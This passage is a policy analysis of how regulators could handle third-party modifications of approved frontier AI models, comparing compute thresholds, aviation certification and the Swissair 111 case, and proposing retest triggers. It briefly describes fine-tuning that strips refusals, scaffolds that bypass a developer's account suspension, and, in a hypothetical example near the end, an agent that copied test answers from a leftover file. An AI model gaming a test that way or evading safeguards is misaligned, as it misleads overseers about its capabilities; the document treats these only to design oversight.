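California's legislature chose a fixed threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below that level, the original developer's duty of reasonable care would have extended to modified copies, including copies that someone had combined with other software, such as scaffolds. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

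California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, counts later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for a frontier model. But a company appears to become a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computing itself, and the law has no separate rule for third parties with smaller computing budgets. Frontier developers must publish a report before they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers set their own criteria for what counts as substantial and explain them in their safety frameworks.

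The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, also covered distillation, which means training a smaller model on a frontier model's outputs to obtain some of its abilities cheaply. The smaller model counted as a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. The EU's method of counting, by contrast, leaves out the compute that trained the larger model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to SB 53.

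For the model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the table shows how much compute a modifier would have to use under each rule to take on a developer's duties.

| Rule | Modifier's compute | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| EU, original compute known | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 33% |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 20% |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6% |
| EU, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.7% |

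The 1 per cent job exceeds only the last of these thresholds.

### Criteria other than compute

Williams and colleagues look for criteria that track risk closely, are easy to measure and hard to evade, and do not catch too many harmless changes. None of the options they list meets all of these requirements. One option refers to the safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

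| Criterion | Example of a rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Type of change | Any alteration of the safety features | Ignores how large the change is |
| Amount of data | Fine-tuning on more than a set number of examples | Misses small harmful datasets and all scaffolds |
| Kind of data | Fine-tuning on data about chemical or biological weapons | Hard to separate from general biology |
| Measured capability | Marked improvement on standard tests | Somebody has to test the modified model |
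| Safety case | The conditions behind the original argument no longer hold | Nobody can assess this until after the change |
| Running cost | Each answer costs a set percentage more | Applies only to some techniques |

Of the criteria for requiring a new approval, measured capability and the safety case track danger most closely, and they can apply to scaffolds as well as fine-tuning. But both depend on results that exist only after the modification is finished. A regulator could still require approval before the modifier releases the new version or sells access to it, though that would not stop someone who modifies a model in private and then misuses it.

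A rule based on the kind of training data can be applied before training starts, because the modifier already knows what is in the dataset. The rule would probably need to define that data narrowly. If "biological data" included every paper on infectious disease, a hospital would need approval for modifications that add nothing to the model's ability to help make weapons.

### A three-question test

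Williams and colleagues combine several criteria in a proposed test, which no government has adopted. It begins by asking whether the original model falls under the regulation at all. If so, the modifier has obligations if the answer to either of two further questions is yes:

- Has the modifier intentionally or knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way?
- Does the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk?

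Reasons to require a modification to get its own approval could include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks from high-risk fields, or heavy use of computing power. The modifier would then have to register with the authority and show that the risk remained acceptable.

A software firm might fine-tune an approved model on hospital records, using far less compute than the EU threshold and with no wish to weaken the safeguards. But fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless. The word "knowingly" then discourages firms from testing, because a firm that finds weaker refusals has to fix them or register, while one that never tests can claim ignorance. A regulator could remove this incentive by requiring a short standard test of refusals after any fine-tuning. If the model passed and had not improved at dangerous tasks, the firm would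 not need approval for the change.

A security company that builds a scaffold for finding software flaws leaves the model's weights and filters alone, so only the question about other risks could show that the scaffold needs its own approval. The answer depends on the baseline. The regulator should compare the model's score in the scaffold, S(M, e), with the best score from the approval tests, S(M, e₀). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model solves 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks in a plain loop and 65 per cent in the company's scaffold. If the regulator's testers had already reached 70 per cent with their best set-up, the scaffold adds nothing beyond what they considered when they approved the model, despite its gain over the plain loop. The more effort testers put into elicitation at the start, the fewer scaffolds will later need their own approval.

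Finally, suppose a hobbyist downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals and publishes the result. This takes trivial compute by the EU's measure, but the hobbyist has obligations under the test because they deliberately altered the safeguards. Williams and colleagues suggest an exemption if the original developer has shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. This exemption could cover most open-weight cases if the regulator based its approval on the model's score without refusals, since the approval would not have relied on the protection the hobbyist removed. The rule on altering safeguards would matter more for hosted models, where a regulator may have approved a model with a dangerous ability because filters kept the public from using that ability.

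### The dispute over a high threshold

The Commission wants most companies to be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden. The original provider must assess its model's systemic risks, but the Commission thinks the provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third threshold will change them, so the modifier must take over that responsibility. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently exceed the threshold. It expects the number to grow as modifiers use more computing power, and it may change its approach.

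This argument works only if the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications. Williams and colleagues doubt that it can predict or guard against all of them. They wrote four months before the Commission published its guidelines, but their objections to compute thresholds apply directly to them. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove safeguards, and a modifier can stop training just below the limit. They suggest that heavy compute use could be one of several warning signs. Their example of a "very high" starting point is 10 per cent of the threshold that brings original models under the regulation. With the EU's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be 10²⁴ FLOP, about 170 times lower than the one-third threshold for the model in the worked example.

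A compute threshold also measures how much compute a modification uses, but a regulator needs to know what the modification does. Davidson and colleagues found enhancements that were powerful but used little compute, which suggests that compute predicts effect too poorly for a threshold of one third to separate minor changes from major ones.

The Commission's worry about the burden is still well founded. Hugging Face reportedly hosted 900,000 models in early 2025. If only 1% of them needed approval, the regulator would receive 9,000 applications. If each application took one examiner 20 working days, the regulator would need about 800 examiners to review them all in a year. Williams and colleagues add that some modifiers would ignore the rules, and that there might not be enough experts to prepare sound safety cases. These are good reasons to require few approvals, but they do not show that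 compute is the right way to decide which modifications need one.

Medicines regulators in the EU and the UK sort changes to an approved drug by risk. A company can make a minor change, such as a small manufacturing adjustment, by notifying the regulator, but needs prior approval for one that could affect safety, quality or efficacy. An AI regulator could similarly accept a short notice for fine-tuning that passes the refusal test and leaves dangerous abilities below the approved score. It could require approval when a modifier disables safeguards the original approval relied on, or when a new scaffold or fine-tune raises dangerous abilities above the approved score. The one-third threshold could remain as a backstop for heavy retraining, which may change a model in ways a fixed set of tests would miss.

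## Certifying a modified product: the aviation procedure and its use for AI

A regulator that requires approval for a modification must also decide what the modifier has to prove and how far it can rely on the original approval. Aviation authorities face these questions often, because airliners stay in service for decades and firms other than the manufacturer alter many of them. In the United States, such a firm applies for a supplemental type certificate, which adds its change to the manufacturer's approval without reopening all of it. This procedure was used to approve an entertainment system that stayed on when pilots used their emergency switch. The system was aboard Swissair Flight 111, which crashed in 1998.

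### The supplemental type certificate

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, which covers the drawings and specifications, the operating limits and any special conditions. The federal rules in eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* classify a later design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness, and as major otherwise.

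| Change to the design | Who makes it | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Anyone | Any method the FAA accepts, even before it sees the data |
| Major | The type certificate's holder | Amended or supplemental type certificate |
| Major | Anyone else | Supplemental type certificate |
| So extensive that the FAA must re-examine nearly the whole design | Anyone | New type certificate |

An applicant for a supplemental certificate must show that the change, and every area it affects, meets the applicable safety rules. The applicant carries out the inspections and tests, signs a statement of compliance, and must let the FAA run its own tests. According to eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, the certificate consists of the FAA's approval of the change and the type certificate it had already issued. The FAA thus relies on its earlier findings for everything the change does not affect.

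Safety rules may have become stricter since the FAA approved the aircraft. Under section 21.101, the changed-product rule, the change and the areas it affects must normally meet the rules in force on the date of the application. The applicant may use older rules if the change is not significant, or where the newer ones would be impractical or add little safety. A change always counts as significant if it abandons the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates an assumption behind the original certification. The FAA also considers earlier design changes, which makes it harder to avoid newer rules by splitting a large redesign into small steps. When the FAA (2000) amended these rules, it cited a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes.

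The rules on supplemental certificates give the modifier no right to the manufacturer's engineering data. Under the U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019), the FAA needs the owner's consent to release data it holds, except in narrow circumstances. The certificate must normally have been inactive for at least three years, the FAA must have failed to find the owner or an heir, and the release must improve safety. Otherwise the modifier has to buy the data or work it out from the aircraft.

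The holder of a supplemental certificate keeps some responsibility for its change. It must supply maintenance instructions and report certain failures in products it made, such as a fire caused by a faulty system, within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred. The manufacturer has the same duties for its own products, and the owner or operator must keep each aircraft airworthy. The FAA can also impose new requirements on both manufacturers and supplemental certificate holders. In 2001 it ordered manufacturers of large turbine-powered airliners, and firms whose modifications affected the fuel tanks, to review approved designs for possible sources of ignition. Manufacturers of existing designs had until December 2002, and modifiers had until June 2003.

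### A winglet retrofit

Suppose an engineering firm wants to sell winglets, upturned wing tips that reduce drag, for an airliner that another company built. Winglets add weight at the end of the wing and increase the forces that bend it, so the change is major. The rest of the aircraft stays much the same, so the firm probably needs only a supplemental certificate.

The firm submits an application describing the design, and the FAA decides which version of the rules the winglets must meet. For an airliner, the application remains valid for five years. If the work takes longer, the firm may have to comply with rules that the FAA has adopted in the meantime.

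The firm's engineers then work out what the winglets affect. They check the strength of the wing and how soon repeated loads could crack it. They also have to rule out flutter, a vibration that can grow until it breaks the wing, and confirm that the aircraft still handles safely. They can leave out the seats and the galley. If the manufacturer won't sell its load data, the engineers have to reconstruct the loads from measurements of an aircraft.

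Next the firm builds a set of winglets, installs them on a test aircraft and shows that the parts match the drawings. From then until the FAA's tests, it may not alter the aircraft without permission. FAA staff check the evidence and may require test flights. If the modified aircraft meets the rules, the firm is entitled to its certificate.

An airline that wants the winglets needs the firm's written permission to use the certificate. It also needs the firm's instructions for inspecting the modified wing. If fatigue later causes a serious crack in a part the firm made, the firm has to tell the FAA.

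### Swissair Flight 111

On 2 September 1998 a Swissair McDonnell Douglas MD-11 flying from New York to Geneva crashed off Nova Scotia after a fire above the cockpit ceiling. All 229 people on board died. Swissair had hired Interactive Flight Technologies to add an entertainment system to its MD-11s. Interactive hired Hollingsead International for much of the work, and Hollingsead hired Santa Barbara Aerospace to certify the installation. The FAA had authorised Santa Barbara Aerospace, as a Designated Alteration Station, to certify such changes on its behalf.

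The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003* describes a serious flaw in how the system drew its power. On an MD-11, non-essential cabin equipment runs on circuits called cabin buses, which the pilots can cut with a single switch. Swissair's checklist for smoke of unknown origin began with that switch. Hollingsead had planned to use the cabin buses, but they could not power the system for all 257 seats, so most of the power came from a circuit that the switch did not control. The designers could have added a relay to turn the system off with the other cabin equipment, or asked the FAA to approve new instructions for pilots, but they did neither. The pilots probably did not know that the system would stay on.

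Santa Barbara Aerospace sent the FAA a letter describing the project as originally planned, and did not correct it after the power source changed. The letter classified the system as "non-essential, non-required". Under the rules, a system with that classification could be analysed using engineering judgement and past experience, and the analysis mainly covered what would happen if the system failed. Nobody had to check whether the system could interfere with an emergency procedure while working perfectly. The FAA does not delegate decisions about how a change affects flight crews, but its specialists accepted the company's conclusion that this change would not affect them.

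An FAA survey of similar entertainment systems approved under other certificates found that pilots could not cut the power to about 10 per cent of them without affecting essential equipment. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Supporting technical information A98H0003*, four FAA specialists spent about four hours in October 1998, after the crash, reviewing the technical data for the certificate that covered the crashed aircraft's system. They wrongly stated that the system was on a cabin bus and concluded that it complied with the rules. The FAA corrected the mistake three weeks later.

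The board found no link between the entertainment system's power connection and the fire's start or spread. The fire was already burning when the pilots switched off the cabin buses, 13 minutes after they first noticed an unusual smell. But one of the system's cables may have started the fire. The board thought the most likely source was an electrical arc from a wire with damaged insulation, which ignited the covering of nearby insulation blankets. In the area where the fire most probably began, investigators found an entertainment-system cable with an arc mark that fire damage could not explain. Even so, CBS News' *No Chance In '98 Swissair Crash* reported that the board could not say unequivocally what had caused the fire. Aviation Week's *Swissair 111 Probe Ends; Safety Benefits Just Beginning* likewise noted that the board's report stopped short of blaming the system's wiring.

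During the investigation, Swissair shut down the system on its 18 jets as a precaution, according to Time's *playing deadly games*. In 2000 the FAA ordered US airlines to replace the flammable insulation on MD-11s and several related aircraft. The FAA (2002) set out procedures and limits of authority for Designated Alteration Stations. In March 2003 the Transportation Safety Board of Canada made a non-binding recommendation (*TSB Recommendation A03-04*) that regulators require a quantitative analysis of whether each system installed under a supplemental certificate fits the aircraft's approved procedures, including emergency ones. In 2007 the FAA adopted stricter rules for aircraft wiring, partly in response to this crash.

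Congress restricted delegation further in 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. For critical design features of airliners, the FAA may not delegate findings of compliance until it has reviewed certain underlying assumptions itself. The statute also covers supplemental certificates.

### Vehicles completed by a second manufacturer

US rules for road vehicles require the original manufacturer to share more information. A truck maker may sell a chassis with a cab to another firm, which adds the body of an ambulance or a delivery van. Under Part 568 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the truck maker must supply a document stating one of three things for each applicable federal safety standard: that the finished vehicle will comply if the second firm leaves certain parts unchanged, that it will comply under specified conditions, or that the chassis does not largely determine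 compliance.

The firm that finishes the vehicle then certifies that it complies. That firm can see which changes would undermine the truck maker's assumptions, but no regulator checks the vehicle before sale.

### A certificate for modified models

No government certifies modified AI models the way the FAA certifies modified aircraft. A certification scheme for AI could combine aviation's prior approval with the document that truck makers supply. Suppose a biotechnology firm fine-tunes an approved model on its laboratory records and builds a scaffold that connects the model to specialist databases. If a screening test showed that the modified system was better at dangerous tasks than the original model was in its approval tests, the firm would have to apply for a certificate.

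The firm would register, name a person responsible for the product and identify the model it started from. It would describe the complete configuration, including its scaffold and token limit. It would submit a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, for each file it holds. If the developer hosts the weights, the developer would have to confirm the version. The regulator could use this register to contact every certified modifier about a newly discovered weakness, much as the FAA did about fuel tanks.

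The firm would also need access to the original test record. Aviation's rules are a poor guide here because outsiders cannot work out which set-ups the original testers tried, whereas an engineer can measure a wing. The developer could supply a document like the truck maker's. It might state that the cybersecurity result holds up to 10 million tokens per task, that the biology result holds only if nobody alters the refusal training, and that the developer makes no claim about versions fine-tuned on laboratory data. The regulator could add the scores and a general description of the best set-up, but would keep secret the test questions and any details that could help someone misuse the model.

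The changed-product rule suggests which version of the tests to use. If the modification invalidates an assumption behind the original approval, the firm would have to pass the test specification in force when it applies. A model that a regulator approved in 2026 and a firm modified in 2028 would then face the elicitation methods of 2028. The testers should apply those methods to the unmodified model as well, so that they can divide the rise in the score:

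total rise = [unmodified, new methods − unmodified, old methods] + [modified, new methods − unmodified, new methods]

Suppose the model scored 40 at approval, the unmodified model scores 55 with the new methods, and the modified version scores 58. The firm's changes account for only 3 of the 18 points. Anyone with the original model can gain the other 15, so refusing the certificate would do little to reduce the danger.

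Aviation's practice of testing only the areas affected by a change would be harder to copy. An engineer can show that adding winglets does not affect the galley, but fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusal of harmful requests on unrelated subjects. The regulator should therefore run a short test of every dangerous ability and investigate further any ability whose score has changed.

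The Swissair case also suggests testing whether the product interferes with the original developer's safeguards. Some scaffolds send a request to another company's model if the usual one refuses or stops responding. If the developer suspended an account for misuse, such a product could keep running on the other company's model. The testers could ask the developer to block a task and see whether the product stops. They should do so even if the firm describes its product as a harmless office assistant, because a reassuring label helped the entertainment system avoid closer analysis. They should also test the final version, since a review of the documents could repeat an error in them, as the FAA's first review did.

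The certificate would also have to limit combinations of modifications. When the FAA approves a major change to an aircraft engine, the approval covers only the configuration on which the applicant made the change, unless the applicant shows that it is compatible with other configurations. An AI certificate could carry the same restriction. In an invented example, a model scores 45 and the regulator's limit is 60. One firm's fine-tuning raises the score to 54, and so does another firm's scaffold. Each would pass alone, but if the gains add up, the combined score would be 63. The gains may overlap, as they did in the tests of Qwen3.5-397B, but the regulator cannot know that without testing the two together.

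Twenty certified modifications can form 190 pairs and more than a million larger combinations, so no regulator could test them all. A regulator could instead test each new fine-tuned version with the three strongest certified scaffolds, and each new scaffold with the three most capable fine-tuned versions. This would miss some dangerous combinations, but the number of tests would grow only in proportion to the number of modifications.

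After certification, the firm would give its customers written conditions of use and report serious problems within a day. Such problems could include safeguards that fail on dangerous requests, theft of the modified weights, or a test score above the certified one. The original developer should also receive the reports, because the same weakness may affect other products. Under the US aviation rules in the eCFR, certificate holders do not have to report failures they attribute to improper use. An AI regulator could not copy that exemption, because misuse is one of the main dangers it is trying to prevent.

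### Where the comparison weakens

Every US civil aircraft has a registered owner and a displayed registration number. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA issues an airworthiness certificate only after finding that the individual aircraft conforms to its type certificate and is safe to operate. An inspector at an airport can see an unapproved winglet. AI models have no register of copies, and nobody can inspect a copy on a private computer without knowing it exists. A hash of the model's weights identifies only exact copies. People often store weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which changes the hash but may barely affect the model's abilities.

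The developer of a hosted model could refuse to run a fine-tuned version that lacks a required certificate, though it could rarely do the same with a customer's own scaffold. Sites that share open-weight models could ask for a certificate number before listing a modified version that falls under the rules. That could stop a legitimate firm from publishing dangerous weights, but it would not stop people from exchanging files privately or using an anonymous account on a foreign site.

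A firm also needs FAA approval, with some exceptions, to make a part if it knows or should know that someone is likely to install it on a certified aircraft. An equivalent rule for AI would cover most general-purpose scaffolds, because people can use them with many models. A narrower rule could apply only to scaffolds that a firm builds or advertises for a high-risk task, such as finding software flaws.

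A firm may also update its scaffold every week, whereas a winglet design may stay the same for years. One such product would occupy nearly five examiners at the 20 working days per application assumed earlier. The regulator could instead approve an automated test procedure and let the firm release any update that passed, as long as it kept the results. The FAA treats minor changes similarly, but this approach leaves much of the judgement to the firm, as the FAA left it to Santa Barbara Aerospace. The regulator would have to repeat some of the tests itself and replace the test tasks regularly, so that the firm could not tune its product to pass them.

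An airline has a strong reason to insist on a certificate, because it cannot legally fly an aircraft with an unapproved major change. Someone who modifies a model to misuse it can run it without anyone's permission and has no reason to apply. Certification is therefore most useful for legitimate firms, whose products could give many customers a dangerous ability. The regulator has to allow for everyone else in the safety margin or in restrictions on access to the original model.

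## Monitoring an approved model and deciding when to retest it

People who modify a model without asking anyone can use up its safety margin before the approval expires. A regulator therefore has to watch for signs that the model's capability has grown, and decide in advance which signs mean the developer must retest it. Outside teams, customers and the developer each hold some of the evidence, and few of them have a duty to report it.

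### Who sees the signs, and when

| Sign of growth | Who sees it first | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| An outside team sets a record with the approved model | The team, then anyone who follows the benchmark | Weeks or months, or for ever if the team keeps it secret |
| Researchers publish a new method | Anyone who reads the paper | Until somebody tries it on the approved model |
| Fine-tuning jobs or usage change | The company that hosts the model | Hours or days, but downloaded weights leave no record |
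| Somebody misuses the model | The victim, the police or the developer | Days or months after the harm |
| Running the model gets cheaper | Anyone who reads price lists | None for listed prices, but private costs are hard to estimate |

Record benchmark scores can become public well after the work is done. ARC Prize announced its verified score for Land's system roughly two months after Land submitted it. Most public benchmarks also measure harmless skills, so a record score in programming only suggests that the model may have become better at hacking.

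The host's records are available soonest, but they show what customers do with the model, not how well it could do those tasks. If an account suddenly uses ten times as many tokens per task, the customer may have built a better agent or a wasteful one. The host also has a commercial reason not to look too closely, since it could lose the approval if it finds something worrying.

Listed prices are the easiest sign to follow, but for a hosted model they are probably the least informative, because Zhu found that they fall slowly once a model is on sale. They also don't reflect savings by people who run open weights themselves.

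### Four kinds of retest trigger

A fixed date is the simplest trigger for a retest. Nobody can dispute that six months have passed, and the regulator can book its testers in advance. But the retest is then due even if nothing has changed, and it may come months after a breakthrough.

A retest trigger based on accumulated progress in elicitation would follow the actual source of growth, if somebody could measure that progress. Every month, the regulator could test a few reference models chosen from the approved models it keeps for measuring the doubling time. If their average time horizon had risen by 40 per cent, or about half a doubling, since an approved model's last test, that model would be due for another. The same measurements would serve every approval. They would miss any method that helps an approved model much more than the reference models, and any method that its inventors keep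 private.

The regulator could instead set a line that a reported result must not cross. This is closest to what the regulator cares about, but people may disagree about whether a model has crossed it. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The company revised the definition in April and July 2026, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met its threshold, based on the models it expected to build, not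 those it had observed. This was nearly four months after the date that METR examined. The case concerns a developer's own progress, but a regulator could face the same disagreement. Defining the line as a score on a named test would leave less room for it.

An incident comes latest of the four triggers, since someone may already have been harmed. It can still reveal a use that no tester thought of. A retest would also help show whether the model had become more capable or someone had just bypassed its safeguards.

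### Anthropic's six-month rule and its successors

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests every three months. One round finished three days late, and Anthropic reported that the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepted six months for the time being but warned that it would be too long once models came closer to being dangerous. Anthropic also disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. In the comments on the post, an Anthropic employee acknowledged "significant under-elicitation" but said the model had been too far from the thresholds for this to matter.

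Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the longer interval. It called for a comprehensive assessment of a new or existing model after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or once "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. Anthropic had no metric for the effect of these improvements, so it counted the six months by the calendar, which made the rule a date trigger in practice. The rule could still oblige the company to reassess a model whose weights had not changed, as a licence would need to do.

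Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this system with Risk Reports on all of the company's deployed models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Neither requirement applies when an outsider improves an existing model. Each Risk Report must give test results for every model it covers, but the policy does not require new tests or the latest elicitation methods. The company may also analyse similar models together.

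Older models may therefore get little attention. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a chapter on misalignment that covers all models other than Mythos 5 and one called Model 2 in a section of about one page. That is reasonable if the stronger models pose every risk that the weaker ones do, but less so for misuse if an older model has weaker safeguards and outsiders have since built better tools for it.

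OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also tied retesting mostly to events within the company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applies to new frontier models, to updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and to significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as opening it to fine-tuning or releasing its weights. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, was closer to Anthropic's old rule. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In February 2025 it dropped those figures and promised regular tests, with an alert threshold set low enough to give warning if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round.

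All of these policies are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi called flexibility the fundamental design principle of the new version of Anthropic's policy. A licence condition would stay in force until the regulator agreed to change it.

### Monitoring and deadlines in the EU Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to monitor, after release, what each of their models can do and how people use it. Suggested methods include watching software repositories, known malware and public forums, paying people who find flaws, and supporting public leaderboards.

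Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The Code's waiver for "similarly safe or safer" models applies here too. This access may be the most useful part of the monitoring for a regulator, because it lets outsiders look for capability growth without waiting for the developer to do so.

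The developer must update the report it gave the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include further training, new tools, more computing at run time, integration into new products, incidents and near misses, and better test methods. These examples cover most of the capability growth that third parties cause.

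| Event | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| The developer releases a deliberate change to the model | Full reassessment and updated report before release |
| The developer learns of other grounds for an update | A "reasonable amount of time" |
| The model is among the developer's most capable on the market | Updated report at least every six months, with exceptions |
| The developer confirms an updated report | Access for the AI Office within 5 business days |
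| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | First incident report within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Within 5 days |
| Death of a person | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

The deadlines for reporting an incident run from the day the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved. If the AI Office accepts that a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send an interim report and deliver the full model report up to 15 business days late.

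The weakest deadline applies to improvements made by outside teams, the kind of growth that matters most here. The developer only has to respond within a reasonable time after it learns of them. The six-month duty would catch some improvements the developer misses, but it stops applying to a model once the developer sells enough better models.

### What modifiers do not have to tell the developer

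A developer can update its report only if it knows what has changed. The AI Act requires developers to share information with firms that build on their models, but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not require those firms to report back. Under the Code, developers tell modifiers and users how to report serious incidents, but this helps only if someone chooses to report one.

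When a modification stays below the one-third compute threshold, the Commission's guidelines do not specify who is responsible for the modified model's compliance. Orrick interprets this as leaving responsibility with the original developer, unless the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name. Under that reading, the original developer may be responsible for changes it does not know about.

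Orrick advises developers to fill the gap by contract. The contract would require the customer to report modifications promptly, supply documentation and allow audits. It could also require the customer to pay for updating the developer's disclosures and to reimburse any fine caused by the customer's breach. Such terms suit a hosted model with known business customers, though an audit right does little if the developer never uses it. Like vetting, an audit right may also not cover the customer's own customers.

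Licence terms are harder to use for monitoring open-weight models, mainly because a developer cannot audit people it cannot identify. A model also loses some of the EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source software if its licence restricts use, modification or redistribution, although the Commission accepts reasonable, safety-related limits on dangerous uses. The Commission has not settled whether a duty to report modifications would qualify as such a limit. This matters less for the most capable models, because the Act denies those exemptions to models with systemic risk anyway.

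### A trigger clause

The following clause is an invented example for a hosted model. It uses the earlier figures of a 4-hour time horizon at approval and a 16-hour limit.

1. At approval, the model had a time horizon of 4 hours on cyber tasks, at a 50 per cent success rate and a cost of up to $100 per attempt. The limit is 16 hours.
2. The licensee shall arrange a full retest by an independent tester, under the test specification then in force, if any of these events occurs:
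   - (a) Six months pass after the last full test.
   - (b) The regulator announces that new methods have raised the average horizon of its reference models by 40 per cent since that test.
   - (c) Anyone reports a result for the model, with any modification, that implies a horizon at least 1.5 times the last tested one at a cost of up to $100 per attempt.
   - (d) The model contributes to a serious cybersecurity incident or a near miss.
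   - (e) The lowest available price for running the model falls to half its level at that test.
3. The licensee shall notify the regulator within two business days of learning of an event under 2(c) or 2(d).
4. Within ten business days of a notice under 2(c), the tester shall check the tasks and scoring behind the result and try the reported method on at least 40 secret tasks. The regulator may cancel the full retest only if the tester finds an error that explains the result, and the secret tasks give a horizon below 1.25 times the last tested one.
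5. The tester shall finish a full retest within 40 business days of the notice or, if no notice is due, of the event. Until then, the licensee shall not raise token limits, add tools or admit new groups of customers.
6. The licensee shall require each customer that fine-tunes the model, or sells a product built on it, to report events under 2(c) and 2(d) within five business days and to allow audits of its test records.
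7. The licensee shall pay for all tests from a fund that it sets up before approval.

The factor of 1.5 is a compromise. A lower factor, such as 1.1, would trigger a retest whenever a noisy measurement came out slightly high. At 1.5, the model's horizon is still only 6 hours, well below the limit. Because the sum is fixed at $100, testers must use more tokens as prices fall, so every retest accounts for cheaper computing.

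### A real improvement and a false alarm

Suppose an outside team publishes a scaffold that gives the model an 8-hour horizon at $70 per attempt. That horizon is twice the tested figure and exceeds the 6 hours in 2(c). The licensee notices the result on the third business day and notifies the regulator on the fifth. By the fifteenth, the tester has found no error and has measured a 7-hour horizon on the secret tasks, so the full retest goes ahead. The tester adds fine-tuning that the team had not tried and, on the forty-fifth business day, nine weeks after publication, reports a 9-hour horizon.

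With a doubling time of eight months, the approval-length formula now gives less than seven months before the model reaches the limit, down from 16 at approval. The regulator must decide whether the approval can continue on the same terms. The clause has worked, but anyone with an account could use the scaffold during those nine weeks. If the model had started at 9 hours, the doubling would have taken it past the limit on the day of publication, and no trigger could have prevented that.

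Suppose another team reports a 12-hour horizon from a public benchmark with only ten tasks longer than eight hours, of which the agent passed seven. The tester reads the transcripts and finds that the agent copied five of those seven answers from a file left on the test machine. With the file removed, the agent passes two of the ten, and the secret tasks give a horizon of 4.4 hours. Both conditions in paragraph 4 hold, so the regulator cancels the full retest.

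The clause requires both because a failure to reproduce the result would prove little by itself, since the team may have withheld part of its code or the tester may have used it badly. The tester should also check whether the approval tests included any of the faulty tasks. A leaked answer would have made the approved score too high, while a scoring program that rejected correct solutions would have made it too low. In either case, the model would need a retest even though the alarm was false.

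Screening saves a good deal of work. If two specialists can screen a report in ten days, that is 20 working days, compared with the 100 assumed earlier for a full test. When three reports in four are false, handling four reports takes 180 working days with screening and 400 without it.

### Old models and who pays for them

If a regulator had approved 50 models and required two full retests of each one every year, it would need 10,000 specialist-days a year, or about 45 people working full time. Many of the tests would find little, because someone who can get a newer and stronger model has no reason to spend months improving an old one.

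That argument fails when the newer model is better protected. A misuser who cannot get past its identity checks may prefer an old model with weak filters, or one whose weights are already on a private computer. The regulator could concentrate on old models that are easy to obtain and close to the limit. For example, it could retest each model after half the time that the approval-length formula allows. With an eight-month doubling time and a 16-hour limit, a model that scored 1 hour would be retested after 16 months, and one that scored 8 hours after four months. Reported results and incidents would still trigger earlier tests. This rule would save the most work on the safest models, but it depends on a doubling time that nobody has measured well.

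If a specialist costs $1,500 a day and computing costs the $43,000 estimated earlier, a full retest costs about $193,000. Two a year for five years would cost $1.9 million. The developer of a popular hosted model could easily pay that. Once the model earned little, the developer would probably retire it rather than keep paying for retests. That would end the cost and most of the danger, but customers who still relied on the model would lose it.

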